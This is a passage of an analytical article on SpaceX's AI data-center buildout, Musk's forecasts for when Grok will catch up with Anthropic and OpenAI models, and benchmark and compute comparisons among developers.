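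SpaceX may also find it harder to borrow. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centers, and predicted "guppy-level death" among the 200 or more firms that mainly rent out AI chips. He argued that SpaceX is safer because it also has Starlink and its rocket business, but that advantage shrinks as rent becomes a larger part of its revenue. SpaceX can probably pay for the 660,000 chips even if Anthropic leaves, but it can't build 10 GW in 2027 without far more rent or outside money than it has now.

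## Will more chips bring Grok level with its rivals?

More chips will help Grok, but probably not enough for it to match the best Claude and GPT models on Musk's schedule. In September 2026 he expected Grok to catch up in two or three months, but Grok 5, the model meant to do it, still hadn't come out by 7 December. Minihard's 220,000 chips may also have added almost nothing to Grok's own supply, because SpaceX seems to have rented about the same number of additional chips to Anthropic.

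### Musk's forecast

Musk made the forecast in two posts on X on 24 September, the day he announced the chip plan. Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reports that he was "cautiously optimistic" about having a model on the level of Fable or GPT-6, the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI, within two or three months. In the second post he wrote that SpaceX would take the lead in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong. The second derivative measures acceleration, so Grok would have to keep improving at an increasing rate. The first deadline is 24 December, and the second is late March 2027.

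Musk has since given later dates. In an interview with China Media Group a few days afterwards, he said that Grok 4.7 wasn't as good as Anthropic's new Opus 5.5, and that Grok might catch up some time in 2027. The headline of PCWPlus' report on the interview, *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól*, puts Grok years behind. The article supports only the weaker claim that Musk partly blamed the gap on having worked on AI for three years, compared with Anthropic's six.

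On 10 November someone asked Musk whether the coming Grok 4.8 could beat Opus 5.5. According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months, which means January or February. The first forecast, made nearly seven weeks earlier, had given the same wait.

Musk's forecasts for Grok have been less accurate than his forecasts for buildings. In November 2025 he said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In the spring he predicted that xAI would catch up within the year and then leave its rivals far behind (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*). By July he was conceding that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's (Zimmermann, 2026,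 *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The model arrived on 21 September, a week or two late. In SpaceXAI's own comparison, it lost two of seven tests to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out when Musk made the prediction.

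### Where Grok stands now

Grok came close to the leaders in the summer, then fell behind as they released new models. The best independent record is an index of model ability that the company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from several tests.

| Date | Grok's position |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 scores 54, fourth in the index and 16 points above Grok 4.3 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, just behind Fable 5 |
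| 4 September | SpaceXAI fourth among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| 27 October | No Grok model in the top six |

In the October ranking, Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Grok 4.7 had been released five weeks earlier. If Artificial Analysis had tested it, it scored no more than 50, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. The July and October scores aren't comparable because the October index uses harder tests.

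Grok also led none of the nine tests in the October index, while Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot each led one. Since then OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google has released Gemini 4 Neon, so a model that reaches September's standard in January will still be behind its rivals.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives a more flattering comparison, in which Grok 4.7 beats Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on five.

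| Type of work | Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | CursorBench 4.0 | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Electrical engineering | EEBench | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Office work | AA Briefcase v1.1 | 1,657 points | 1,487 points | 1,678 points |
| Long terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Legal work | Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
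| Medical reasoning | HealthBench Professional | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

The company chose these tests, and the first is named after Cursor, which SpaceX is buying. The table also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, although it was already available. Still, the results suggest that Grok does well in engineering and law but badly on tasks that require hours of work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.

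Grok is also cheap. SpaceXAI charges $6 for a million output tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5.1. Musk thinks many practical tasks don't need ever more intelligence, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026). If he is right, Grok could win customers without matching the best models, though that is a different goal from the one he set in September.

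### What could Grok do with more chips?

The most obvious use for more chips is a larger training run. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which of the two would become Grok 5.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Large models usually activate only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose the 6-trillion-parameter model activates a tenth of them and trains on 100 trillion tokens. Both numbers are guesses, since SpaceX hasn't published either. The run then needs

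6 × 600 billion × 100 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A GB300 can do about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its rate for 8-bit numbers. Together, 220,000 of them could do 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. No training run reaches that speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on up to about 16,000 H100s, it reported using 38 to 43 percent of their maximum speed. At 40 percent, Minihard's 220,000 chips would finish the run in about 19 days.

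The 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 32 days on the same assumptions. If the smaller model used all its parameters for every token, it would take more than six months. Meta's rate may also be too optimistic for Minihard, which has almost 14 times as many chips and probably two separate clusters.

More chips also let researchers test more ideas. Researchers can't be sure that a new mix of data or a change in the model's design will work, so they try it on a small model first. A trial one thousandth the size of the run above takes about four days on 1,000 GB300s. With 220,000 chips, researchers could run 220 of these trials at the same time. Those extra trials may matter more than the size of the final run, if researchers have enough good ideas to test.

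A growing share of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.7 a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and a longer run of reinforcement learning, with more problems that take many hours to complete. These problems take a lot of computing power because the model may write a huge amount of text before it gets a single grade.

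The remaining chips serve users. Musk says the number of people using Grok Bot, a personal assistant, is doubling about every month, though the company hasn't published figures. If that continued, doubling the service's chips would cover only about a month of growth, and chips serving users are unavailable for training.

Chips that start work in late December will be too late for a model due on 24 December. To help Grok take the lead by late March, new chips would have to start the main training run by about January, leaving time for reinforcement learning and safety tests. But Epoch AI doesn't expect Gun Range until early February.

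### Three buildings for training, one for inference

SpaceX is giving Macroharder, Minihard and Gun Range fast networks for training, and Spam a simpler one for inference. Training needs a fast network because the chips exchange data at every step. If the model processes 100 million tokens per step, the 19-day run takes a million steps of about 1.6 seconds each.

If SpaceX spreads each copy of the model over 16 racks, every GPU has to send about 21 gigabytes per step. At 400 gigabits a second, the speed of the network cards at Colossus 1, this takes about 0.4 seconds, and the GPUs can do part of it while they calculate. At a tenth of that speed, it would take more than four seconds, and the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting.

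Even a model with 6 trillion parameters could fit in one GB300 rack for inference. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 6 terabytes, and the rack's GPUs have about 20 terabytes of memory in total. Little data then has to travel between racks, so SpaceX can save money on switches and fiber.

Spam could still help with training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. Spam's chips could run these attempts at night, when fewer people use Grok, and send the results to the training buildings to update the model.

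### How much of Colossus 2 is left for Grok?

About 345,000 chips, or 45 percent of Colossus 2, would be left for Grok and Cursor once Minihard is full. This assumes that Anthropic's October terms add about 221,000 chips and that those chips and Google's 110,000 are all at Colossus 2.

| Stage | Chips at Colossus 2 | Rented to Anthropic and Google | Left for Grok and Cursor | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
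| Early October 2026, before Minihard | 550,000 | 205,000 | 345,000 | 63% |
| With Minihard and Anthropic's new terms | 770,000 | 425,000 | 345,000 | 45% |
| With Gun Range and Spam | 1,190,000 | 425,000 | 765,000 | 64% |

Anthropic's expansion almost exactly offsets the first new batch of chips, so Grok gains almost nothing from that batch. Grok would start to benefit with Gun Range, but only if SpaceX doesn't rent that out too, perhaps to Microsoft or Google.

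Grok may have had even less in practice. If Epoch AI's November estimate of the site's power is right, the site can run only 550,000 to 580,000 chips at full speed. If SpaceX gives its paying customers all the chips they rent, Grok is left with 125,000 to 155,000, about a quarter of what the site can run.

### Who has more computing power?

The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reported a 2025 forecast that xAI would pass Meta and Anthropic in computing capacity by the third quarter of that year but stay well behind OpenAI. Anthropic, at least, has since overtaken xAI.

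| Developer | Computing power | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, for Grok and Cursor | About 0.7 GW | 345,000 chips at Colossus 2, if all have power |
| Anthropic | At least 2 GW | Amazon's New Carlisle site and the chips rented from SpaceX |
| OpenAI | More than 1.9 GW | The company's own figure for the end of 2025 |
| Google | At least 0.2 GW | Only the chips rented from SpaceX |
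| Meta | Unknown | – |

These figures are rough, and all of the rivals' numbers are too low. Anthropic's leaves out the chips it uses at Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's leaves out everything it added in 2026. Google's own data centers are far larger than anything it rents in Memphis. But Google and Meta also use their chips for search, advertising and other products, and don't publish how much of their computing capacity they use to develop models. Chips also differ in how much work they do per watt.

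Although Musk owns one of the largest data centers in the world, Anthropic has more computing power in Memphis alone than Grok does. Anthropic's rented chips there amount to about 1.07 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 870,000 for the chips left to Grok and Cursor.

If SpaceX finishes Gun Range and Spam and keeps all the chips, Grok and Cursor will have about 1.6 GW. But Grok's rivals are building too. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centers at 40 campuses that are well into construction and due in 2027. Grok's supply of computing power could double without its share of the world's total rising.

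### Is computing power what holds Grok back?

Musk thinks they largely will. He told a staff meeting that whoever expanded computing and data fastest over the next two to three years would win, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also expect the new data centers to bring "cheaper and smarter AI" and faster progress. They point out that GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest models came from giant sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia.

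Grok's history gives this view some support. With a larger base model and more reinforcement learning, Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in all seven tests in SpaceXAI's table. Its score on the long terminal tasks rose from 20.3 to 38 percent in less than six weeks. But SpaceXAI also changed the tasks the model practiced on, so the improvement can't all be attributed to extra computing.

The same is true of the 16-point jump in July. SpaceXAI developed and introduced Grok 4.5 with Cursor, and Peers gives Cursor part of the credit in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. If Cursor's data and staff accounted for much of the jump, SpaceX gained more from the partnership than from another building.

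The rankings give a better reason to doubt that chips are the main limit, since developers evidently differ a lot in how much they get out of each chip. In early September, Artificial Analysis placed SpaceXAI ahead of Google, which has far more computing power. Moonshot, which almost certainly has far fewer advanced chips than SpaceX, ranked between them, directly behind SpaceXAI. By late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all the models tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 percent. Grok 4.7 had scored 38 percent on that test by SpaceXAI's own count, although the two testers may have set it up differently.

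Staff turnover may be part of the reason. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that xAI had strong researchers but lost many of them. It linked the departures to 12-hour days and seven-day weeks. More of the founding staff left in the spring of 2026. Researchers who leave take with them what they learned from failed experiments, and the remaining staff may have to repeat them, which more chips can speed up but not prevent.

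SpaceX's software seems to have been a problem too. Musk said in December that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training, reinforcement learning and inference from scratch in C and C++, with help from people who had worked on Starlink and Starship. The size of that job suggests the old software didn't use the chips well. If the rewrite raised the share of the chips' speed that training uses from 30 to 40 percent, it would have the same effect as adding a third more chips, without new turbines. SpaceX hasn't published the before and after figures for its own clusters.

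SpaceX's data might give it an advantage that its rivals can't easily buy. Musk plans to train Grok 5 on 25 years of the company's engineering records, and told employees in August that Grok would in a way "be trained on you", according to Fortune (2026). In September he said that Grok had so far used only a little of the engineering data from Tesla and SpaceX. These records could make Grok unusually good at designing machines, but they seem less likely to close the gap in software, where Anthropic is strongest.

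In the spring, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that Grok had fallen so far behind that Musk's computing capacity was too valuable to use on it. Grok's summer recovery made that look premature. But in October, while Musk was promising to overtake Anthropic within months, SpaceX rented Anthropic about as many additional chips as Minihard holds. This suggests that Musk didn't think another 220,000 chips would be enough to put Grok in front, though it doesn't mean he has given up on Grok, because SpaceX needs the money to keep building.
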